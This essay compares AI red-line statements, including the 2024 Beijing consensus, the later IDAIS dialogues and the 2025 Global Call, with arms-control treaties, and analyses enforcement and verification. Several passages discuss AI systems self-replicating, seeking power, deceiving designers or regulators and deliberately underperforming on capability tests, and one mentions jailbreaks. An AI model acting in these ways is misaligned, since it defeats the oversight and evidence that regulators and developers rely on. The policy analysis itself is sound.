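# AI red lines statements compared with treaty prohibitions

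## What makes a prohibition enforceable

An AI red line is a proposed absolute limit on what AI systems may do or what people may use them for. Scientists and public figures have published several lists of such limits since 2024. One is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Chinese and Western researchers issued after a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of conferences on the risks of advanced AI. Another is the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, which urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed it, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site.

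Some of these proposed bans, such as the one on AI systems that help people design weapons of mass destruction, read much like the opening articles of arms control treaties. The Beijing signatories invited the comparison by recalling how scientists and governments worked together during the Cold War to avert nuclear war. But a treaty article is backed by international law, and often by reporting duties, inspectors and criminal statutes, all of which a published list lacks unless someone adds them.

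Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Which models qualify changes from year to year, so a rule for them needs a threshold, a stated level of computing power or capability at which the rule starts to apply. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to register all models and training runs above such a threshold.

### Limits on use and limits on behaviour

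In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight other members of the Forum's council on AI separate unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours. A red line on use limits what people do with AI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, restricts how people use AI-based video surveillance. The software may well be capable of forbidden uses, but the person who deploys it for one breaks the rule. A red line on behaviour limits what an AI system does, or is able to do, whatever its user wants. Russell and his co-authors give the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with some independence) that must not spy on people through webcams, even where this would help with a legitimate request.

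Legislatures can handle forbidden uses of AI as they handle most human misconduct, by punishing offenders afterwards. Forbidden behaviour by an AI system is more like a fault in an aircraft or a reactor, because it can occur without anyone intending it or the developer foreseeing it. The World Economic Forum group therefore expects behavioural red lines to need some mix of penalties and design requirements that developers must meet before release.

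Either kind of prohibition needs a definition precise enough to test. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* proposes marking out conduct that is clearly acceptable and conduct that is clearly not, then working through cases to shrink the grey area between them. Self-replication suits this method because copying is an identifiable act with an identifiable result. Power-seeking, another item on the Beijing list, is much harder to define. A system that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless job might or might not count. The essay suggests defining power-seeking roughly as an action that leaves the system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future, but this would seem to cover a good deal of ordinary software behaviour, such as installing a useful tool. The Forum group concedes a similar difficulty with its ban on advice about weapons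 of mass destruction, because the effect of advice depends on what the user already knows and intends.

### Four kinds of instrument

A sentence forbidding AI systems to copy themselves would have different legal effects in a treaty, a political declaration, a company pledge and a domestic statute.

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, concluded in 1969 (official British text: Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title (Article 2). A state becomes bound by consenting to the treaty. It can do so by signature, where the negotiators agreed that signature should suffice, or by a further formal step such as ratification or accession (Articles 11 to 15). Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can act for a state by virtue of their office. Others generally need written authority,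 and an unauthorised person's act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it (Articles 7 and 8). A state that has signed but not yet ratified must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose (Article 18). A state that does not join has no obligations under the treaty (Article 34), although a treaty rule can come to bind outsiders as custom (Article 38).

A state becomes a state party once it has consented to be bound by a treaty and the treaty is in force for it. It must then perform the treaty in good faith (Article 26), and it cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so (Article 27).

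Article 60 defines a material breach as a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If one party to a multilateral treaty commits such a breach, the others can unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either with the offender alone or among all parties. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. If the breach radically changes the position of every other party, any of them may suspend its own performance. Disarmament is the natural example, since one state's secret arsenal alters the security of all the others. This remedy is awkward for a weapons ban because it releases the law-abiding parties from the prohibition and does nothing directly to stop the offender.

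States can also leave a treaty on its own terms or with the consent of all the parties (Article 54). If the treaty has no exit clause, a party may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give twelve months' notice (Article 56). Some arms treaties allow withdrawal on broad grounds. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN disarmament office (UNODA).

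A political declaration is a public statement of intent, by governments or others, that creates no legal duty. A government that ignores one may still lose some reputation. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union signed such a declaration on identifying risk thresholds that frontier AI must not cross without effective safeguards.

At the same summit, 20 technology organisations signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. A company pledge has one advantage over a treaty because it comes directly from the people who build the models. But the company can generally rewrite it unless a statute or contract makes it binding.

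A domestic statute binds people and companies within a state's reach, and courts and regulators enforce it. The EU AI Act is, for practical purposes, a domestic statute, although a union of states adopted it. It bans social scoring and subliminal manipulation, among other uses. A statute may not reach developers abroad, however. To address this, the Beijing signatories proposed that countries get access to global markets only if their AI rules pass an international audit.

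An effective AI ban would probably need more than one of these. A treaty binds states, but companies build most frontier models, so each state party would have to pass a statute applying the prohibition to those companies. Chemical weapons law already works this way. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must criminalize the forbidden activities in domestic law, as Dunworth (2019) explains in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*. Those domestic laws apply to individuals, whom the treaty does not bind.

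### Binding rules without a court or police

A legally binding rule can still be hard to enforce. Dunworth notes that no higher authority can punish states for breaches, and that states have seldom taken weapons disputes to court. Under the main dispute clause of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a case can go to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, only by mutual consent. No party had used the clause when she wrote. The Marshall Islands did file cases against all nine nuclear-armed states, arguing that they had failed in their duty to negotiate disarmament. Only the United Kingdom was both a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and subject to the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. In 2016 the Court declined the case against the United Kingdom too, because it found no evidence that the two countries were in dispute when the case was filed.

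Arms treaties therefore depend mostly on detection, the reaction of other states and national criminal law. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, shows that detection has come from many sources. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found inconsistencies in North Korea's first declaration that pointed to hidden plutonium. Libya confessed to its nuclear programme in 2003. In other cases, states supplied satellite images and intelligence. Online videos gave many observers their first sign of the 2013 chemical attack at Ghouta, Syria, although competing accounts of what had happened and who was responsible soon followed.

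The response to a breach usually starts with consultations and fact-finding, and may escalate to sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council. General international law also allows countermeasures, which are steps one state takes against another in response to a breach. The United States once refused to let French planes land during a dispute over an air services agreement, and a tribunal upheld the move. Dunworth thinks it is unclear whether states may take countermeasures under an arms treaty, particularly where the treaty forbids the use of a weapon and so has a humanitarian character.

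This loose arrangement has a better record than one might expect. Revill and colleagues report that outright violations of treaties on weapons of mass destruction are rare, though they can count only violations that came to light. Part of the reason is that the vast majority of states have never held these weapons, so they give up little by complying. AI developers compete on speed and capability, so they would give up more by observing a red line close to a capability they want to sell.

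### Five questions for any prohibition

The same five questions apply to a prohibition whether scientists, a company or a hundred governments wrote it.

1. Whom does it bind? Someone must owe the duty, and must have accepted it or be subject to a lawmaker who can impose it.
2. What exactly does it ban? The answer should let a stranger sort most cases into permitted and forbidden, and should settle whether the ban covers an ability, an act or a purpose.
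3. How would anyone see a breach? This is the evidence half of verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party is keeping a rule. For AI it includes testing models, and ordinary testing has a known gap: people search deliberately for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, so a low average failure rate proves little.
4. Who decides that there was one? In arms control the answer is rarely a neutral judge. Revill and colleagues find that judgements turn on the gravity of the alleged breach, the credibility of the accuser, the investigative tools available and the politics of the moment, including the power of the states involved.
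5. What follows? Possible answers range from technical help for a party that has slipped up, through fines and trade sanctions, to the collapse of the agreement.

### When cheating pays

The last three questions feed into a simple condition from the economics of deterrence. Let *p* be the chance that a breach comes to light and the responsible body confirms it, *C* the cost to the cheater if that happens, and *G* the gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay when

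*p* × *C* > *G*

In an invented case, a company would gain $100 million by ignoring a ban, and the penalty is $300 million. Evidence of a breach emerges half the time, and the regulator reaches a finding in half of those cases, so *p*, the probability of a finding, is one quarter. The expected cost of cheating is $75 million, less than the gain, so a company that looks only at money will cheat. A penalty above $400 million would deter it, as would raising *p* above one third, whether through better monitoring or a more decisive regulator.

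In practice nobody knows *p* or *C* accurately. Punishing a violator also harms the states that do it, so they may never carry out the threat. There is a deeper disagreement about why states comply. One school Dunworth describes holds that they do so only when it directly serves their interest, which makes strong sanctions essential. The other looks to longer-term concerns, such as reputation, the health of the international system and officials' own commitment to the rules, and would put more effort into helping states comply. The inequality fits the first view well, but it fits the second only if *C* is defined so broadly that it covers almost anything.

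The condition also does not fit cases where nobody decided to cheat. Several early failures under the Chemical Weapons Convention came from problems with implementation or disagreements over what the text meant. An AI system that accidentally crosses a behavioural line is a similar case, although the prospect of a fine may still make its developer more careful.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that fines and even prison terms cannot deter behaviour that leads to a permanent loss of human control. The essay therefore proposes that developers prove in advance that their systems will stay within the lines, as nuclear operators must show very low failure probabilities before they start a plant. It acknowledges that developers of many current language models probably could not do so, but would still apply the standard and require them to redesign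 their systems. Taken literally, that could keep many existing systems off the market, so requiring advance proof demands much more of developers than the short list of prohibitions suggests.

### Two sentences side by side

The Beijing line on replication is that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself" without a human's express approval and help. Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each state party undertakes never under any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. Article I answers only the first two questions. The rest of the Convention has to answer the others, and it should be compared with the "roadmap" that the Beijing signatories attached to their list.

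| | Beijing line on replication | Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody | 189 states parties |
| What exactly does it ban? | A system's ability to copy or improve itself, or to create systems of similar or greater ability, without human approval and help | Developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological weapons |
| How would anyone see a breach? | The roadmap recommends registration and model testing | Mainly through what other states observe and report |
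| Who decides that there was one? | No one yet; the roadmap calls for new multilateral institutions | The parties in consultation (Article V), or the Security Council after a complaint (Article VI) |
| What follows? | Nothing yet; the roadmap calls for enforcement mechanisms | Whatever the Security Council or individual states choose, plus any penalties in national law (Article IV) |

The subject of the Beijing sentence is an AI system, which cannot ratify a treaty or pay a fine. To enforce the line, someone would have to rewrite it as a duty on people, such as a rule that no company may train or release a model with this ability. They would then have to settle questions that the original leaves open. The duty could fall on the company that trained the model, the firm that runs it, or a user who strips the safeguards from a downloaded copy. The words "be able to" suggest that a laboratory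 would be in breach as soon as the ability existed, even if the model never copied itself. The sentence also requires human approval without specifying whose, so a criminal who tells a model to copy itself onto stolen servers could meet that requirement.

The signatories of the AI red lines statement could not have bound a state. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among them, all scientists with no authority under the Vienna Convention to consent for a government. Senior Chinese officials heard the proposal the next day and expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but enthusiasm is not a form of consent. By contrast, even the four states that have signed the Biological Weapons Convention without becoming parties have a limited duty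 not to defeat its purpose.

The Beijing line is fairly clear, because copying can be tested for. Biological weapons are in some ways harder to police, since much of the same biology serves both medicine and weapons, and Revill and colleagues note that this makes it difficult to detect a breach unambiguously from a distance. When they wrote, the Convention's support unit had three staff and neither the mandate nor the capacity to look for breaches. The Convention's procedures can also fail to settle a complaint, as in 1997, when the parties held a formal consultation on Cuba's accusation of biological aggression by the United States and the outcome was ambiguous. Still, Cuba could point to a promise, a state that had made it, and a meeting at which to complain, whereas someone with evidence that a model had copied itself would have none of these under the Beijing line.

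## The 2024 Beijing statement by AI scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023, when Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin convened a meeting near Oxford. The participants already wanted developers to convince regulators that a system would not cross red lines, both before release and, for the most advanced models, during training, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. A second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the list of red lines.

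Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Noema has a stake in the dialogues because its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, helped host the third one. The comparison is still useful, because the Pugwash scientists could not bind governments either, and their influence depended on who attended and who listened.

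### Who signed, and who listened

The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted the Beijing meeting with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on 10 and 11 March. On the first day, the participants discussed research agendas and possible regulation, and agreed on the text of the statement. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that Chinese officials heard it the next day, along with company heads including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the start-up 01.AI.

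IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 signatories, most of them academics. The Chinese signatories included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu AI, Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed, although Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, later signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. The text contains no promise on behalf of Zhipu AI, though Zhang Peng could presumably have made one.

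Only the organisers have described the officials' enthusiasm, and they do not name the officials or report what they said. Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* reproduces a press report that described the officials' attendance as a sign of tacit endorsement. That inference seems weak, since governments also send people to meetings to find out what others think.

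Some similar ideas later appeared in Chinese policy documents. In July 2025 the World AI Conference in Shanghai released an action plan that included shared platforms for AI safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation, cautions that the conference, not the central government, issued the plan, and that no government body has publicly taken responsibility for implementing it. In a 2026 speech, Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford, still doubted that China's leaders share the scientists' specific worry about systems that pursue the wrong goals. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published a day before the speech, seemed to define human control more broadly, to include preserving human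 judgement. A Chinese official could therefore sincerely support "human control" while meaning something quite different from the Beijing list.

### The five lines

The Beijing lines mostly concern behaviour, in the terms the World Economic Forum group later used, because each has an AI system as its subject. But they restrict different kinds of things, and each relies on at least one word that nobody has defined.

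| Line | What it restricts | Undefined threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | An ability | "similar or greater" abilities |
| Power seeking | Actions | "unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | An effect on what people can do | "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | An ability | "serious" losses or "equivalent" harm |
| Deception | An ability | "consistently" |

The red line on replication or improvement requires both human approval and human assistance, so a system must not be able to copy itself if either is absent. An engineer may approve a copy and load it onto a new server, but a model that copies itself unasked and unaided is plainly over the line. Cases with only approval or only assistance are harder. If an engineer tells a coding agent to start a second copy of itself and does nothing more, the engineer has approved the copy but has not helped to make it,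 so on a literal reading the agent is over the line. The same is true of an agent that runs a company's servers and starts more copies of itself whenever traffic rises, unless writing its standing instructions counts as help. A system that tricks a technician into entering a password has assistance without approval, and is rightly prohibited.

Dropping the assistance requirement would allow the harmless cases, but it would also remove the part of the rule that is easier to enforce. Approval doesn't change what a model is able to do, so a model that can copy itself unaided with approval can probably also do so without it. A developer can, however, design a system to need assistance, for example by giving a person the only key that unlocks a new copy. An inspector could then test whether the system can unlock a copy without the key.

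The red line is harder to apply to self-improvement. A model that writes training code for its successor under researchers' direction has both human approval and assistance. As the researchers do less of the work, their assistance becomes nominal, but the line sets no minimum level of assistance. The line also covers only new systems of "similar or greater abilities", so a general model might not cross it by building a narrow one that is expert only in designing viruses.

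**Power seeking.** The word "unduly" implies that an AI system may acquire some power. A trading agent that doubles its capital gains influence over the market, which may be what its owner wanted. One way to make the red line testable would be to forbid a system to acquire money, computing power or access beyond what its operator has granted. However, this would not cover a system whose operator had granted it far too much.

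**Weapon development.** This line depends on uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do a task from using an AI system. Researchers can measure uplift by comparing a group given an AI system with a group given only the internet. They would still have to decide how large a difference is substantial, and for whom, since a novice and a trained virologist will gain different amounts from the same model. The organisers' announcement described a ban on systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction, but the signatories wrote "design". A model that helps someone rescue a failed laboratory procedure may contribute to production without designing anything. The statement's reference to the biological and chemical weapons conventions might cover such help, though it is doubtful whether an AI system can violate a treaty between states.

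**Cyberattacks.** The financial loss from an attack depends partly on the victim. The same program might cost a small shop a day's sales and a hospital millions, so an evaluator would need a standard set of targets before judging whether a model has the forbidden ability. The word "autonomously" also narrows the ban considerably. On the most natural reading, it excludes attacks in which a criminal directs a model through each stage, though these may do as much damage as attacks a model carries out alone.

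### Deception and the 1972 agreements

The red line on deception prohibits AI systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they can or will cross any of the other red lines. This protects the evidence that regulators would need to enforce those lines. The ban does not cover other lies, such as a chatbot misleading a customer about a refund.

Much of the evidence about the other four lines comes from capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, run before or after its release. If a model can recognise a test and deliberately do badly, a low score no longer shows that the model is safe. This lowers *p*, the chance of a confirmed finding in the deterrence condition, for all four of those lines.

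The United States and the Soviet Union faced a related problem in May 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an Interim Agreement limiting launchers for offensive missiles. Neither agreement provided for on-site inspectors, and each side would monitor the other by "national technical means of verification", chiefly satellites. Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement therefore forbade each side to interfere with the other's technical means or to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. A state that blinded a satellite would be in breach even if all its missiles were within the limits, and the accuser would not have to prove what the interference had hidden.

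The deception line has the same advantage, but it differs in who does the hiding. In 1972 the danger was that a government would conceal its missiles. An AI system might mislead its own developer as well as the regulator, which is why the Beijing signatories named both as possible victims. However, they left out deception by people. If a company knowingly gives a regulator false test results, its model may not have crossed the line, because the company did the deceiving. A treaty would need to forbid deception by developers as well as by their AI systems.

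The 1972 clauses and the Beijing line also differ on intent. The clauses covered only *deliberate* concealment, and expressly allowed the parties to continue their current construction and overhaul practices. The Beijing line requires no intent. If a model does badly on a test only because the evaluators wrote poor instructions, they still get a false picture of its abilities. The word "consistently" is presumably meant to exclude such accidents, but poor instructions can mislead evaluators every time. And a model that deceives them only once, on the most important test, could stay within the line.

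Proving a breach is also awkward, because designers do not know about the deception while a model is consistently fooling them, and once they catch it, the developer can reply that it was not consistent. Evaluators could partly avoid this problem by giving a model a reason to do badly in some trials and none in others, then comparing the scores. A ban on any detectable attempt to mislead an evaluator would be easier to enforce than the present wording.

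When the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, they also had their own satellites to check each other's compliance. The treaty established a Standing Consultative Commission where either side could raise its suspicions. By contrast, someone outside an AI company usually needs the company's cooperation to examine an unreleased model.

### The roadmap

The signatories followed the list with a "Roadmap to Red Line Enforcement", most of which concerns governments. It starts with the national registers of models and training runs. The threshold for registration could be based on capability or on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Registration was meant to inform governments about the most advanced systems and enable them to stop dangerous ones from spreading or operating. National regulators would then adopt globally aligned requirements,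 which the international audit would check before a country got access to global markets.

The audit would examine a country's regulations rather than its models, so a country could pass with excellent statutes that its regulators never apply. The market penalty would also affect developers unevenly. It would hurt a company that sells mainly abroad, but a company with a large home market could absorb the loss more easily, and a military laboratory that sells nothing would be unaffected. It is also unclear how customs officers or regulators would exclude a model that anyone can download for free. And a country that relied on foreign AI systems might be reluctant to shut them out.

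The roadmap also reverses the usual burden of proof. Under most arms treaties, an accuser has to produce evidence that a state has cheated. The Beijing signatories wanted developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems would not cross the lines, so a lack of evidence would count against release. This would make the regulator's work much easier if it were clear what counted as convincing. The signatories suggested rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. These are very different standards, and a developer free to choose would offer tests. The Beijing text also doesn't specify who must be convinced, whereas the Oxford participants had named regulators.

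The signatories also called for multilateral institutions with enforcement mechanisms, and asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The statement sets no other numerical target and gives no figure for the registration threshold.

Many elements of the roadmap resemble those of a treaty. Registration is like the declarations that states make under some arms treaties, the audit is like an inspectorate, and loss of market access is a sanction. But the auditors have no right to enter any site, and a country that disputes their findings cannot appeal. The roadmap also lacks voting rules and a procedure for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a line. It could serve as the agenda for a negotiation, but nearly all of the difficult bargaining remains to be done.

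### What the later dialogues changed

The third dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024, focused on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The resulting text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), incorporates the list by reference and adds many enforcement mechanisms.

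The Venice statement's most useful addition is the early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. For models above it, developers would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the case before training or deployment continued. The threshold makes vague words like "substantially" less of a problem, because a regulator can intervene at a measurable point before the red line without settling exactly where the line is. The Venice signatories did not set the threshold, so someone still has to choose it.

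They were also more sceptical of testing than they had been six months before. They wrote that tests give only a coarse-grained understanding of a model and cannot guarantee safety. They wanted outside auditors to have access to a developer's staff, systems and records, which would help if a company lied about its model. They proposed monitoring models after release and automatic checks that would shut a model down if someone ran it outside the setting for which its developer had shown it to be safe.

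An international body would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that member states adopted minimum measures, such as registration. The signatories called for research into how states could check each other's claims about training runs, including through mechanisms built into AI chips. Loss of market access remained a possible penalty. Futurism noted that the signatories had not said whether the new institutions would be part of the United Nations, and found the statement relatively vague about the risks. The criticism about vagueness is fair for the Venice text alone, since the concrete list remained in the Beijing text.

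Deception became the main subject of the statement signed in Shanghai in July 2025. The signatories wrote that some AI systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, points out that the earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future. The signatories asked for safety assurance from developers, research on systems that are safe by design, and global red lines that are verifiable and behavioural.

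Requiring verifiability is an improvement, and the word "unduly" would be hard to reconcile with it. The move to behaviour, however, would make enforcement harder. Three of the Beijing lines forbid an ability, so a regulator could in principle enforce them before release. A ban on behaviour would let a company keep a model that can copy itself, as long as the model never does so, and the regulator would have to monitor the model for as long as it was in use. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a partner in the meeting, kept part of the older approach in a risk framework it wrote with Concordia AI, which has both red lines and early-warning indicators for risks including self-replication and strategic deception.

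The statement from the April 2026 London dialogue departed much further from the Beijing text and contains no list of red lines. It covers cyberattacks and biological misuse, and mentions loss of control only as a later risk. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought some damage was now likely. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the full statement in English and Chinese.

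The London signatories accept that dangerous models will exist. They propose that governments and developers agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and delayed release, and give trusted defenders early access so that they can fix vulnerabilities first. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks might well rule out a model with the most advanced attack capabilities altogether. In biology, the London signatories reported that controlled studies had found "substantial" uplift in writing virology protocols. That comes close to the Beijing wording on weapons, but they did not declare the line crossed. A virology protocol is not necessarily a weapon design, and no one is responsible for deciding whether help with writing one crosses the line.

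The London signatories went further in wanting the cyber thresholds to rest on a "legal compact", because they thought voluntary commitments alone would not be enough. They did not specify whether this meant a treaty, national laws or contracts with developers. They directed the proposal at non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, whereas the Beijing cyberattack line applies to any AI system, including those of intelligence services. Washington and Beijing may find it easier to cooperate against criminals than to restrict their own hackers.

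Even this narrower target needs more drafting, because the statement's English and Chinese texts define non-state actors differently. The English text includes "non-governmental entities", while the official Chinese translation covers actors without government authorisation. A private firm that hacks on a government's orders is therefore a non-state actor only under the English definition. This difference does little harm in a scientists' appeal, but in a treaty it could excuse a large part of state-sponsored hacking.

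### The five questions

The scientists have made most progress on how to gather evidence, and very little on who would owe a duty.

| | Beijing, March 2024 | Later dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody, including the signatories' employers | Still nobody; the London signatories asked for a legal compact |
| What exactly does it ban? | Three abilities, one kind of action and one effect on users, all without measurable limits | Venice added early-warning levels without figures; Shanghai turned to behaviour; London proposed conditions on release |
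| How would anyone see a breach? | Registration, testing and proof from developers | Audits with access to staff and records, monitoring after release, and research on checking other states |
| Who decides that there was one? | International auditors would judge national rules, but nobody would judge a particular model | Under the Venice plan, national authorities and independent experts would judge safety cases |
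| What follows? | Loss of market access for countries with inadequate rules | Venice kept the market penalty and added shutdown of models outside their approved setting; London proposed delayed release and restricted access |

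## The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines and how governments answered it

The organisers launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly's 80th session. Its one demand is an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and it adds that the lines must be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Unlike the Beijing scientists' list of prohibitions, which had no adoption date, the call sets a deadline without listing the red lines.

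Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign and its website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). By the organisers' count, more than 200 people and 50 organisations had signed at the launch, and more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed by late July 2026. The people included 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award winners and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

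The Global Call's signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. Nobody from those three companies had signed the Beijing statement. All three men signed as individuals, and the list of signatory organisations includes the Chinese developer Z.ai but none of their employers. Another signatory, Ahmet Üzümcü, used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, so he has more experience than most of enforcing a ban. The presidents and prime ministers who signed had left office and could not bind their countries.

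### Ten examples, none of them endorsed

The organisers do not endorse any particular red line, and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. However, the FAQ on *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives ten examples, divided into those about how people use AI and those about how AI systems behave.

| Kind | Example | What the rule would prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Nuclear command | Delegating launch authority or critical command decisions to AI |
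| Use | Autonomous weapons | Deploying or using weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear accountability |
| Use | Mass surveillance | Using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance |
| Use | Impersonation | Using or deploying systems that pass themselves off as human |
| Use | Children's safety | Generating child sexual abuse material, or enabling hidden or manipulative contact with minors |
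| Use | Superhuman persuasion | Deploying systems that out-persuade human experts and manipulate large populations |
| Behaviour | Cyberattacks | The "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Behaviour | Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that facilitate their development |
| Behaviour | Self-replication | Developing or deploying systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation |
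| Behaviour | Termination | Developing systems that nobody can shut down immediately once humans lose meaningful control |

These are closer to legal rules than the Beijing lines are. Each prohibits a human action, such as developing, deploying or releasing a system, so a legislature could turn it into a duty on companies without first working out who is responsible. The self-replication example also drops the Beijing requirement of human assistance, so an engineer who tells a coding agent to start a second copy of itself would comply. But an inspector would have to find out whether someone had authorised the copy, rather than just whether the system needs a person's help to copy itself.

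The verb in each rule determines when it starts to apply. A company could build a model that helps people make nerve agents and keep it in its own laboratory, because the rule against such models applies only once they are deployed. It is unclear whether letting staff use the model counts as deployment. The cyber example applies even later, at release, and only if the release is uncontrolled. A developer that gave a cyberattack agent to vetted security firms would presumably comply, as would an intelligence service that kept one for itself.

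Part of the cyber example would cover systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". This depends on how quickly defenders act, so the same model could be lawful one year and unlawful the next if software companies became slower to issue repairs. A developer would find it hard to test for that before release.

The ten rules also have no counterpart to the Beijing line on deceiving designers and regulators. The nearest is the ban on impersonating humans, which protects ordinary users. A model that deliberately failed its safety tests would not break any of the ten rules by doing so.

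### The treaty the organisers want

Any future treaty, the organisers say, should rest on three pillars:

- a clear list of prohibitions;
- verification mechanisms that are robust and open to audit;
- an independent body, established by the parties, to oversee implementation.

The organisers expect enforcement to work at several levels. The treaty would harmonise the rules so companies could not escape them by moving to a laxer country. Governments would write the rules into domestic law, license advanced systems, require safety audits and impose severe penalties. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would develop standard auditing methods and check systems from any company or country. The organisers think the existing network of national AI safety institutes is well placed to help with this.

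This plan at least outlines answers to most of the five questions. The treaty would bind states, national law would bind companies, the technical body would collect evidence, and companies that broke the rules would face penalties. The plan is least detailed on what happens to a state that cheats, for example by exempting its own military laboratories or declining to punish a national champion. The organisers mention no sanction for this, whereas the Beijing roadmap at least included loss of market access.

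The call asks for a working agreement by the end of 2026, but the FAQ on *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes two less ambitious outcomes for that date, both of which would only start the process. In one, the General Assembly would pass a resolution that welcomes a set of red lines and invites negotiations. In the other, ministers from a group of willing states would announce talks on a binding treaty. Fifteen months was unlikely to be enough to negotiate a treaty, set up an inspectorate and pass national laws, so the FAQ is probably the fairer standard for judging what governments did.

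The organisers say the rapid pace of AI development justifies the hurry. They cite a 2024 survey of forecasts by Google DeepMind in which experts thought AI systems might be able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. If that is roughly right, a treaty that took the usual number of years would come too late to prevent this ability.

### Six workshops

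In the six months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries to work out what the red lines might be. The first was in New York in October 2025. The next was in London at the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, where 76 experts from 16 countries took part. Workshops in Singapore, Delhi and Paris followed, with two in Paris. Officials attended from the European Union, the United Kingdom, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The organisers do not mention any American or Chinese officials, although researchers from frontier companies in the United States and "the East" attended.

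According to *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the same six areas of risk came up independently at every workshop:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

"Independently" is probably too strong a word, because the same organisers convened the meetings and had already published examples in all six areas. Still, it is useful to know that officials from Brazil and Japan worry about similar things.

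People can agree on an area of risk without agreeing on what to prohibit. For example, two people who both fear loss of control might disagree about whether to ban systems that can copy themselves or to allow them as long as an operator can switch them off. The organisers speak only of "potential convergence on what counts as unacceptable" and report no agreed wording for any of the six areas.

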